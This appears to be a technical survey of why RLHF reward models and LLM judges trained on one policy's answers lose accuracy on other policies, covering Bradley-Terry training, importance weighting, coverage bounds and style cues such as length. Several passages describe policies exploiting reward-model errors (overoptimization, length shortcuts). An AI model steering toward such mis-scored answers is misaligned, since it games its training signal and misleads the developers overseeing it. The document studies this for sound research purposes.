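# Reward models fitted to one policy's style and their accuracy on other policies

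## How a reward model comes to depend on the policy that produced its training data

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's answer and returns a number, higher for answers that people would prefer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chat assistants. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit the reward model to those comparisons, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers use a reward model because human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, whereas the model can score millions of answers without anyone reading them.

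The comparisons, though, are always between answers that a particular language model wrote. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained its chatbot of that name. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw answers from two variants of the model, and chose the better one. Meta collected these choices in weekly batches, trained reward models on them, used the reward models to train a better chatbot, and repeated the process through five versions. Each round changed the kind of answer the chatbot gave, so a reward model fitted to one version's answers had to score the next version's, which no annotator had compared. *Llama 2* reports that accuracy "can quickly degrade" in this situation and attributes the problem to "hyper-specialization". Meta therefore gathered new comparisons using the latest version before each new round.

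A reward model trained on one chatbot's answers might be less accurate on a new chatbot's because the new answers are harder to tell apart, or because they are unlike anything in the training data. It might also have relied on a habit of the old chatbot that the new one doesn't share, such as writing more when it had more to say.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

A policy is a language model treated as a source of outputs. Given a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$. A reward model learns from the answers of a source policy and then scores the answers of a target policy. During reinforcement learning, the target policy changes with every update. Answers sampled from the current policy are on-policy, and answers from any other policy are off-policy.

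A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. To turn such pairs into scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a hidden quality $R(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference in quality:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

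Equal quality gives a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the resulting training loss in a way that keeps the source policy $\pi^1$ in view:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^1}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim P_{\pi^1}}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_w) - R_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

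The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the human's actual choice. That probability is calculated from the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. The loss is 0.13 when the preferred answer scores two points higher, 0.69 when the scores are tied, and 2.13 when the preferred answer scores two points lower. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimize the average loss. *Llama 2* also used a variant that requires a wider gap in score when annotators called one answer significantly better, but this variant still averages over the collected pairs.

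The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss. A score of 3 means little unless you compare it with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

The expectation in the loss is an average over pairs that the source policy produces, weighted by how often it produces them. An answer that the source policy almost never writes has almost no influence on the loss, however badly the reward model scores it. The loss also doesn't depend on why the preferred answer is better, so the reward model can lower it by using any feature that separates preferred from rejected answers in these pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may add points for length and keep adding them at lengths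 where extra words no longer help.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the preferred answer in the training data but isn't what makes that answer better. Policies differ in their typical length, formatting and phrasing, which together make up a policy's style signature. A shortcut based on one policy's signature may not work on another's.

### Judges that write their verdicts

The reward models in *Llama 2* are language models whose output layer, which normally predicts the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Other judges (models that score or compare answers) keep the ability to write. In the usual form, described by Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, the judge receives a question and two answers, optionally writes out its reasoning, and then names the better answer.

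The two designs overlap. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) lists scalar judges, which output only numbers; generative judges, which output only text; and semi-scalar judges, which output both. Developers can also get a number from a written verdict. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a method that scores answer A by the log-probability the judge assigns to the letter "A" at the position of the verdict.

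A judge trained to explain its verdicts still depends on its source policy, because the explanations it learns from are about particular models' answers. In the recipes that Singh and colleagues study, a stronger teacher model writes several verdicts with explanations for each pair of answers, and the researchers sort these by whether the verdict is correct. They then train the judge either to imitate the correct ones or to make them more likely relative to the incorrect ones.

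Experimenters can prompt an ordinary language model to compare two answers before training it as a judge, but a new scalar output layer gives no meaningful score until they have trained it.

### Accuracy on which pairs?

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer that the reference label prefers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it for a prompt $x$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of outputs:

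$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,\mathcal{D}}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y')) = \mathrm{sign}(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y'))\big]\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the judge's score, $r_G$ is the true reward, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two rank the pair the same way and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on a set of prompts is the mean over the set.

A reward model's accuracy is defined only relative to the pairs it is measured on, $\mathcal{D}$. The same model has one accuracy on the source policy's pairs, another on the target policy's, and another on any public benchmark. Accuracy can also vary widely within one test set. The helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs where they had rated one answer significantly better, and on 54.7% of those where they had rated it negligibly better or were unsure. A test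 set with more of the close pairs would have given the same model a lower overall accuracy. Razin and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to on-policy outputs, so a benchmark of other models' answers can mislead.

Judges that read two answers together have an extra weakness: the verdict may change when the answers swap places. Singh and colleagues therefore use consistent accuracy, which credits the judge for a pair only if it names the better answer in both orders:

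$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat V(x)=V^*(x)\ \wedge\ \hat V(\bar x)=V^*(\bar x)\big].$$

In this formula, $x$ is the question with both answers, $\bar x$ is the same material with the answers swapped, $\hat V$ is the judge's verdict, $V^*$ is the correct verdict, and $P$ is the set of test pairs. A judge that always names the first answer scores 50% on ordinary accuracy averaged over both orders, but 0% on the stricter consistent accuracy. A judge that guesses at random each time scores 25% on consistent accuracy, so a score of 40% is better than guessing. A reward model that scores each answer separately ranks them the same way in either order, so its ordinary and consistent accuracy are equal.

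### Who supplies the right answer

Measuring a reward model's accuracy requires reference labels, and developers wanted to avoid paying for human labels for every new policy. Gao and colleagues replaced the human annotators with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They sampled pairs of answers from a policy and marked whichever answer the gold model scored higher as preferred. They generated 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Since the gold model can score any answer at little expense, they could measure a proxy's errors at every stage of a policy's training.

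The gold model is deliberately larger than the proxy models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this gap imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for the trained network to capture. The setup is still used with newer models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, pairs a 70-billion-parameter gold model with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

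The setup measures disagreement with another learned reward model, the gold model. Gao and colleagues say that it leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want, and they warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with each other. Such correlation is a particular problem for studying shortcuts, because if the gold model also overrates long answers, a proxy that rewards length will look accurate. The gold model was also trained on outputs from a particular policy, and its labels may become less accurate as the target policy moves away from that one.

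Using questions with checkable answers avoids this problem. Singh and colleagues build pairs from one correct and one incorrect response to mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checks a reward against an answer key on the policy's own samples during training. However, an answer key can only show whether a response reached the right result, so it can't be used to decide which of two condolence letters is better.

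### Three reasons for a fall in accuracy

A reward model may be less accurate on the target policy than on the source policy for three reasons. First, the pairs may be harder for any reward model to rank, because a stronger policy may make subtler mistakes, so that its good and bad answers look more alike. Second, the target policy may produce outputs that were rare or absent in the training data, such as long derivations where the source policy gave short replies, and the loss never constrained how the reward model scores them. Third, the reward model may rely on a cue that pointed to the better answer in the source policy's outputs but no longer does in the target policy's.

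Statisticians have a general version of this division. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the rise in a model's error between a training distribution $P$ and a target distribution $Q$ by way of a shared distribution $S$, which puts most of its weight on inputs common in both. With $\ell_P(x)$ and $\ell_Q(x)$ for the expected error on input $x$ under each distribution,

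$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_P] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[\ell_Q-\ell_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_Q]\big).$$

From left to right, the terms on the right-hand side represent a larger share of hard but familiar inputs, a change in the relation between inputs and labels, and poor performance on inputs that were rare or unseen in training.

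A person's preference between two given texts shouldn't depend on which policy wrote them, and Ackermann and colleagues rely on this when they derive their correction. So if a reward model's input is the full text of both answers, the middle term, which measures change in the relation between input and preference, is zero. But Cai and colleagues allow a summary to replace the full input. If the summary is the difference in length between the two answers, that relation can change: the longer answer may usually win under one policy and win only half the time under another. A shortcut breaks when the relation changes in this way for a cue the judge was using.

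### Comparisons that separate the causes

To measure how much a reward model's accuracy depends on the policy that produced its training data, researchers have to keep the test set fixed and change the training data. Comparing one reward model's accuracy on two policies doesn't isolate this effect, because one policy's outputs may be harder for any model to judge. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, describes the same problem in wheat detection. A model trained to find wheat heads in European photographs may do worse on North American ones because the fields look different, or because the wheat grows more densely there and the heads are harder for any model to find.

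For judges, this means three versions of the same base model: $J_0$ with no judge training, $J_{src}$ trained on the source policy's pairs, and $J_{tgt}$ retrained on the target policy's pairs (also called refreshing). $\mathrm{Acc}_{src}$ and $\mathrm{Acc}_{tgt}$ denote a judge's accuracy on held-out pairs from the source and target policies.

| Comparison | What a positive gap reflects |
|---|---|
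| $\mathrm{Acc}_{src}(J_{src}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{tgt}(J_{src})$ | All three causes mixed together |
| $\mathrm{Acc}_{src}(J_0) - \mathrm{Acc}_{tgt}(J_0)$ | Harder pairs, as far as an untrained judge can show |
| $\mathrm{Acc}_{tgt}(J_{tgt}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{tgt}(J_{src})$ | The benefit of training on the target policy's pairs |
| $\mathrm{Acc}_{src}(J_{src}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{src}(J_{tgt})$ | The benefit of training on the source policy's pairs |

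If the untrained judge loses as much accuracy as the trained one, harder pairs are the natural explanation. This control is easy to run, and *Generalization Analogies* (2023) uses a version of it as a baseline for reward models. It is imperfect because an untrained judge has biases from pretraining, and one that starts near chance accuracy can't drop much further.

The retrained judge is the stronger control because both judges are tested on the same pairs. The last row of the table checks whether the target policy's answers are simply better training data. If they are, the retrained judge would also be more accurate on the source policy's pairs. Under specialization, meaning accuracy that comes from fitting the source policy and disappears on the target, each judge would be more accurate on pairs from the policy it was trained on.

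The two training sets must also differ only in the policy that produced them. Singh and colleagues use the same questions for both groups of models and take both answers in each pair from a single model, so the judge cannot rely on style differences between models. When labels for the target policy are scarce, *WILDS* suggests training on a mixture of source and target data, though the result may underestimate how well a fully retrained model could perform.

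Retraining can't show whether a reward model lost accuracy because the outputs were unfamiliar or because a cue it relied on stopped predicting quality, since retraining fixes both problems. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the suspected cue, such as length. In an invented example, a reward model is right on 90% of pairs where the longer answer is better and on 40% of the rest. If the longer answer is better in 70% of the source policy's pairs, overall accuracy is 75%. If it is better in only half of the target policy's pairs, overall accuracy falls to 65%, even though accuracy within each group hasn't changed. Unfamiliar outputs would tend to lower accuracy within the groups. Researchers can also change the length or formatting of answers while keeping the content the same, and check whether the scores change.

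## Theory: why a judge can be accurate on one policy and wrong on another

A judge can make the best possible use of one policy's comparisons and still do worse than chance on another policy's answers. A small invented example shows that this can happen even when training has no errors, data is plentiful and people's preferences stay the same.

### A judge with two cues

Suppose a judge can detect only two cues in a pair of answers, one for quality and one for length. The quality cue, such as a rough check of the facts, points to the better answer 80% of the time, whichever policy wrote the pair. The length cue points to the longer answer, which is better in 90% of policy A's pairs, 50% of policy B's and 30% of policy C's. The cues are conditionally independent, which means that once we know which answer is better, the chance that one cue is right doesn't depend on whether the other is.

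With independent cues, the best judge adds up log-odds. A cue that is right with probability $p$ adds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ in favor of the answer it points to. Let $q$ be $+1$ if the quality cue points to the first answer and $-1$ if it points to the second, and define $\ell$ in the same way for length. If the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, the best judge for policy A uses

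$$\ln\frac{P(\text{first is better}\mid q,\ell)}{P(\text{second is better}\mid q,\ell)} = q\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}+\ell\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 1.39\,q+2.20\,\ell.$$

This rule also minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss on A's pairs, so a judge limited to these two cues would converge to it with enough data. Because 2.20 is larger than 1.39, the judge always picks the longer answer, even when the quality cue favors the shorter one. The quality cue affects only how confident the judge is.

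| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 72% | 40% | 24% |
| Only the length cue right | 18% | 10% | 6% |
| Only the quality cue right | 8% | 40% | 56% |
| Neither cue right | 2% | 10% | 14% |
| Accuracy of the judge fitted to A | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| Accuracy of a quality-only judge | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Siding with length makes sense on policy A, where the cues disagree in 26 of every 100 pairs and the longer answer is better in 18 of those 26. On policy C, the cues disagree in 62 of every 100 pairs, and the longer answer is better in only 6 of those 62.

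The judge's confidence is also wrong on the other policies. When both cues favor the same answer, the judge gives that answer a 97% chance of being better. This is correct on A, but on C the favored answer is better only 63% of the time. The judge's average loss is 0.25 on A, 0.88 on B and 1.19 on C. Its losses on B and C are worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each answer a 50% chance on every pair.

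Suppose a new judge is fitted to equal numbers of pairs from A and B. The longer answer is better in 70% of these pairs, which gives length a log-odds weight of 0.85. The weight on quality is still 1.39, so the new judge follows quality whenever the two cues conflict, and it scores 80% on all three policies. Its accuracy falls by ten points on A but rises by thirty on B and fifty on C, although the pool contained none of C's answers. If more than three quarters of the pool came from A, the length cue would be right more than 80% of the time and the judge would again follow length when the cues conflict.

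A judge that could identify which policy wrote each pair would be even more accurate. It could use length on A and ignore it on B, reaching 90% accuracy on A and 80% on B. A reward model might be able to do this because it takes the full text of each answer as input, but that depends on which functions of the text its network can represent.

### The best fit depends on the source policy

A model is well-specified if some setting of its weights reproduces the true probabilities for every input, and misspecified if none does. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and labels the same. A change of policy is a covariate shift for a reward model, as long as people judge the texts and not their source. Ackermann and colleagues argue that covariate shift and misspecification together are enough to make a reward model fail on a new policy.

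Let $\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta)$ be the counterpart of the training loss $\mathcal{L}^{\pi^1}(\theta)$ for pairs from a later policy $\pi^i$. Each loss has its own best setting of the weights:

$$\theta^\circ=\arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\pi^1}(\theta),\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta).$$

As the number of source comparisons grows, ordinary training reaches the loss of $\theta^\circ$. The reward model that would serve the current policy best is $\theta^*$, and by definition

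$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ)\ \ge\ \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*).$$

The two sides are equal when the policies are the same, but a misspecified model generally leaves a gap between the two sides when the policies differ. More source data can't close this gap, because they only make the estimate of $\theta^\circ$ more precise.

Suppose people like answers more as they grow to 300 words and less beyond that, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed number of points per word. If it is fitted to a source policy that writes 100 to 300 words, it will add points for length, even though it should subtract them when scoring a target policy that writes 300 to 600 words. More comparisons of the source policy's answers would not correct this, because they would only make the estimate of the same positive slope more precise.

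Ackermann and colleagues built a toy version of the problem in which an answer is a point on a plane, the true reward is a wavy surface over that plane, and the reward model is a network with one hidden layer of four units, too few to reproduce the whole surface. The network ranked points well near the initial policy, but its accuracy fell quickly as training moved the policy away. The true reward rose at first and then declined.

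### Reweighting the old comparisons

The same analysis suggests a correction that needs no new labels. The developer can give more weight to any old pairs that the target policy would produce more often than the source policy did. This is importance weighting, which Hidetoshi Shimodaira studied for covariate shift in 2000.

The derivation starts from the probability of one labeled comparison. A policy $\pi$ receives prompt $x$ with probability $P(x)$ and writes the two answers independently, and a person then prefers $y_w$. For any pair of answers, the ratio of this probability under the new policy to that under the old one is

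$$w(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{P(x)\,\pi^i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{P(x)\,\pi^1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi^i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The prompt probability cancels because both policies face the same prompts. The preference probability cancels because people judge the texts alone. What remains are probabilities that the two language models can compute. Multiplying each old pair's loss by $w$ turns an average over the source policy's pairs into an average over the target policy's:

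$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim P_{\pi^1}}\big[w(x,y_w,y_l)\,l(x,y_w,y_l;\theta)\big],$$

where $l$ is the loss on a single pair. If the new policy is three times as likely to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times.

In the two-cue example, correcting A's data for policy C gives an average weight of 7 to pairs in which the shorter answer was better and one third to the rest. About 100 of every 1,000 pairs from A are of the first kind, and they carry 70% of the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares), the 1,000 pairs are equivalent to about 200 equally weighted pairs if each has the average weight for its kind, and to fewer if weights vary within a kind.

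Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the error that remains. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the weights that minimize the reweighted loss on $N$ comparisons, let $C_l$ be the largest possible loss on a pair, and let $W$ be the largest importance weight. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\tilde\theta)-\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*)\ \le\ W\left(C_l\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}+4\,\mathfrak{R}_{N}(\mathcal{F})\right).$$

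Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of score differences that the reward model can express. Its Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F})$ measures how well they can match random labels on $N$ pairs. For models with bounded weights, this complexity shrinks as $N$ grows. So if $W$ is finite, enough old comparisons will give the best available reward model for the new policy.

When the policy does not change, the same bound holds with $W=1$, so the shift multiplies the whole right-hand side by $W$. The first term in the brackets shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so offsetting a tenfold increase in $W$ requires a hundred times as many comparisons. With 100,000 comparisons, scores between −1 and 1, and a 95% guarantee, that term adds about $0.018\,W$ to the bound. At $W=38$ it adds 0.69, and the bound no longer rules out a reward model that ties every pair.

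Weights between language models can be far larger than 38. If the new policy gives each token (a word or piece of a word) of a 200-token answer 1.05 times the probability the old policy did, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely, and a pair of such answers has a weight of about 300 million. The bound is a worst case, and the actual error may be much smaller. But a few large ratios can substantially inflate the variance of the weighted estimate, as Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) note in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*. They propose averaging models that apply the correction to different degrees.

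Some of this noise may come from changes that don't affect quality. The probability of an answer depends on every word in it, so a policy that only changes its phrasing still produces extreme weights. In the statistical model of *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026), each coordinate that shifts without affecting the prediction multiplies the leading term of the weighted estimator's error by $1+\tau^2/3$, where $\tau$ is the size of the shift. Fifty such coordinates with $\tau=0.5$ would multiply it by about 55. The paper addresses this by learning which coordinates matter for the prediction and computing weights from those alone.

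Ackermann and colleagues control the variance by flattening the weights. In their language-model experiments, they raise each weight to the power 0.001, which would turn a weight of 300 million into 1.02, and they also limit the weights by mixing the two distributions. They acknowledge that this brings back some bias. Policies trained with the resulting reward models outperformed those from standard RLHF, but this is weak evidence for the theorem, because the theorem concerns the unflattened weights and the weights used were close to equal.

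They also try to show that ordinary, unweighted training remains worse however many comparisons it uses. Writing $\hat\theta$ for the unweighted fit, they bound its extra loss on the current policy by

$$\big[\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\hat\theta)-\mathcal{L}^{\pi^1}(\hat\theta)\big]+\big[\mathcal{L}^{\pi^1}(\theta^*)-\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*)\big]$$

and state that both brackets are positive whenever the policies differ. This doesn't follow from the definitions. The first bracket is negative if the unweighted reward model finds the new policy's pairs easier to rank. With unlimited data, the definitions guarantee only that the sum isn't negative, and a positive upper bound is compatible with an actual gap of zero. The better argument for a lasting gap is misspecification itself, as in the case of the 300-word answers.

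### If the reward model can represent the true reward

The argument changes if the reward model is well-specified, meaning that some setting of its weights gives the true probabilities. *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides (Tian, 2024), proves that this setting is then best on average under any distribution of inputs. For any single input, the expected loss of a wrong probability exceeds that of the true probability by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which is never negative, so the true weights are best on each input and therefore on average. For a reward model, this means that $\theta^\circ$ can be the same as $\theta^*$. With unlimited comparisons from a policy that produces every kind of answer, ordinary training finds scores that also rank the next policy's answers correctly.

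Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extend this to finite data. They consider ordinary training on $n$ source examples with no weighting. Under regularity conditions, and once $n$ passes a threshold, the extra loss on the target is, with high probability, at most

$$c\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)\log(d/\delta)}{n},$$

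where $d$ is the number of parameters and $c$ is a constant. The matrices $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information under the source and target distributions, which measures how precisely data from each would determine the parameters. They also prove that no other method using the same source data can do better by more than a constant factor.

When source and target are the same, the trace equals $d$. Suppose a model has ten parameters, one of which is the weight on length. If the source policy's answers are all about equally long, the source might be a hundred times less informative than the target about that weight. If the parameters don't interact, the trace then rises from 10 to 109, and the developer needs about eleven times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The error still disappears as $n$ grows, unlike under misspecification.

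Ge and colleagues show that importance weighting is less efficient than ordinary training when the model is well-specified. When the model is misspecified, ordinary training fails and weighting is optimal in certain worst cases, provided the ratios are bounded. A developer who doesn't know whether the model is well-specified can therefore lose accuracy with either method.

Researchers disagree about whether reward models are well-specified. Ge and colleagues argue that modern networks are expressive enough to make the assumption approximately true, while Ackermann and colleagues treat the human reward as generally outside the set that the network can represent. A larger network helps with only part of the problem, because the Bradley-Terry model also has to be right. That model gives each answer one hidden quality score, and so, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance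 of Online Data*, it excludes cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Annotators with different tastes can also produce a mixture of preferences that no single score reproduces. The Bradley-Terry model is also misspecified in the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, which always mark the gold model's higher-scoring answer as preferred. Under Bradley-Terry, no finite difference in score gives a preference with probability one.

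### Thin coverage brings the problem back

Even a well-specified reward model learns little about answers that its source policy rarely produced. Suppose the source policy produces a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 times. A set of 100,000 pairs, or 200,000 answers, then contains about 20 of that kind. If the target policy produces that kind half the time, the scores for half of its output depend on about 20 comparisons. Two reward models trained on the same data from different random seeds could easily score such answers differently.

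Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that no clever method avoids this cost in the worst case. Their setting has one prompt, $d$ possible answers and preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with a true reward that the learner can represent. The learner receives $n$ comparisons of answers from a fixed base policy and tries to recover the target policy that the true reward implies, which they show is equivalent to learning the true preferences. For any learner, there is a case in which the expected KL divergence from the target to the learner's estimate is at least of the order of

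$$\min\left(\frac{C}{n},\ \frac{1}{d^2}\right).$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how much more the answer features that determine reward vary under the target policy than under the base policy. In the cases that Kim and colleagues construct, it grows as $e^R$, where $R$ limits how far apart the two policies' parameters can be, so each unit added to $R$ multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 2.7. If another language model wrote the answers in the dataset, the bound uses that model's coverage instead of the base policy's. A typical training run may need far fewer comparisons than in these adversarial cases.

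These results concern errors in learned preferences, but developers care about the policy that training produces. Fluri and colleagues (2025) study that policy's regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best achievable true reward, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. As Ackermann and colleagues summarize the result, a reward model with a small training error can lead to a policy with large regret under distribution shift, even if the size of that error is known.

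Optimizing a policy against a reward model favors answers with high scores, even when the scores are mistaken. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on one answer, which it overrates by one point and which the source policy writes once in a million times. Its average squared error on the source policy's answers is one in a million, so a developer testing on those answers would probably never notice the mistake. If another policy learns to give that answer every time, the reward model will be wrong by a full point on every answer that policy gives.

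Song and colleagues give exact conditions. They score a policy by its expected true reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r^*(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

The KL divergence here is the average logarithm of the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the new policy's answers. Global coverage requires this ratio to stay below a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ for every policy and every answer. Local coverage requires it to stay below a constant $C_\varepsilon$ only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $\varepsilon$.

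Their negative result concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy then has an implicit reward equal to $\beta$ times the logarithm of the same ratio, up to a constant for each prompt. Whenever global coverage fails for a reference policy, there is a policy with $J(\pi)=-\infty$ whose implicit reward has an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}$ on the reference policy's answers.

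The proof needs only three possible answers, of which the reference policy never writes the third. If the implicit reward is too low by 0.01 on the other two, with $\beta=0.1$, they get 9.5% too little probability. The missing probability goes to the third answer, which makes the KL penalty infinite. The infinity comes only from the penalty, since the true reward stays bounded. An ordinary language model gives every answer some positive probability, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is finite, but it can still be enormous if that probability is tiny.

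When global coverage holds, Song and colleagues prove that the DPO policy falls short of the best policy by at most $O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}}\big)$. For RLHF with a separate reward model, local coverage is enough. If the learned scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R'/\beta$. If the reward model also has an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}$ on the reference policy's answers, then

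$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{rlhf}})\ \le\ O\big(C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}}\big),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

This gives a theoretical reason for the KL penalty developers routinely use, which keeps the policy where errors measured on the reference policy still help predict errors on the new one. The protection can be weak, though. Song and colleagues calculate that under a KL limit of $\varepsilon$, an answer's ratio can be as large as $\exp(\varepsilon/\pi(y\mid x))$. For an answer that the new policy gives half the time, a KL divergence of 5 allows a ratio of about 22,000. A policy can therefore stay within a modest KL limit and still concentrate on answers that are rare in the reward model's training data.

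A reward model can also train one policy faster than another even if it is equally accurate on both. Razin and colleagues study reward variance, which is how much the scores differ among a policy's likely answers. If the scores are nearly equal, training is slow, even if their order is perfect. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the average variance raised to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, they also construct two reward models and two groups of starting policies such that each reward model trains one group quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly. When a new policy improves more slowly under an old reward model, low variance may be the reason, even if the model still ranks the policy's answers correctly.

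### Style and the size of the effect

These theorems show that a reward model can specialize to one policy, but none of them identifies style as the cause. Importance weights depend on the probabilities of whole answers, and a policy can change those probabilities as much by learning new facts as by starting to write bulleted lists. The two-cue example involves a stylistic shortcut only because the shortcut is one of its assumptions.

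The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the bounds give only ceilings or worst cases. In the example, the judge fitted to policy A follows length over quality because length is the better predictor on A's pairs. Had the longer answer been better in 75% of those pairs instead of 90%, the judge would have followed the quality cue whenever the two conflicted, and it would have scored 80% on all three policies. Whether a real judge specializes in this way depends on how well length, formatting and phrasing predict the preferred answer in its training data, and on how well it can detect quality.

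## Diagnostic studies: the length, formatting and phrasing cues that judges use

A judge can rely on a policy's style only if the style is recognizable in the text, and it usually is. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers to the same prompts from each of five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). They fine-tuned a text-embedding model on 10,000 answers from each to classify answers by the model that wrote them. The classifier was right for 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

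### What makes a model recognizable

To find out what the classifier was using, Sun and colleagues altered the answers in one way at a time and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy, five chat models |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Paraphrases by another language model | 91.4% |
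| Chinese translations | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Formatting only, with a placeholder for all other text | 73.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice alone is nearly enough to identify which model wrote an answer. A linear classifier that sees only which words and word pairs an answer contains reached 85.5% accuracy. GPT-4o tends to write "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tends to write "according to" and "based on". But the model can still be identified more than 90% of the time after its answers are translated into Chinese, so part of the signature must lie in what each model includes and how much detail it gives. Style is therefore hard to isolate, because a change of policy changes both the phrasing and some of the content.

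Asking models to change the length or format of their answers only slightly reduces how accurately the answers can be traced to the model that wrote them. Among four smaller open models, accuracy was 96.3% for ordinary answers, 93.0% when the prompt asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when it asked for plain text.

In RLHF, the target policy is usually a later version of the source policy, and related models are harder to tell apart. The classifier reached 59.8% accuracy in distinguishing four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing gives 25%. It reached 96.8% in distinguishing Qwen2.5-7B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. That training changes a model far more than one round of RLHF does, so the signatures of successive RLHF versions may differ much less.

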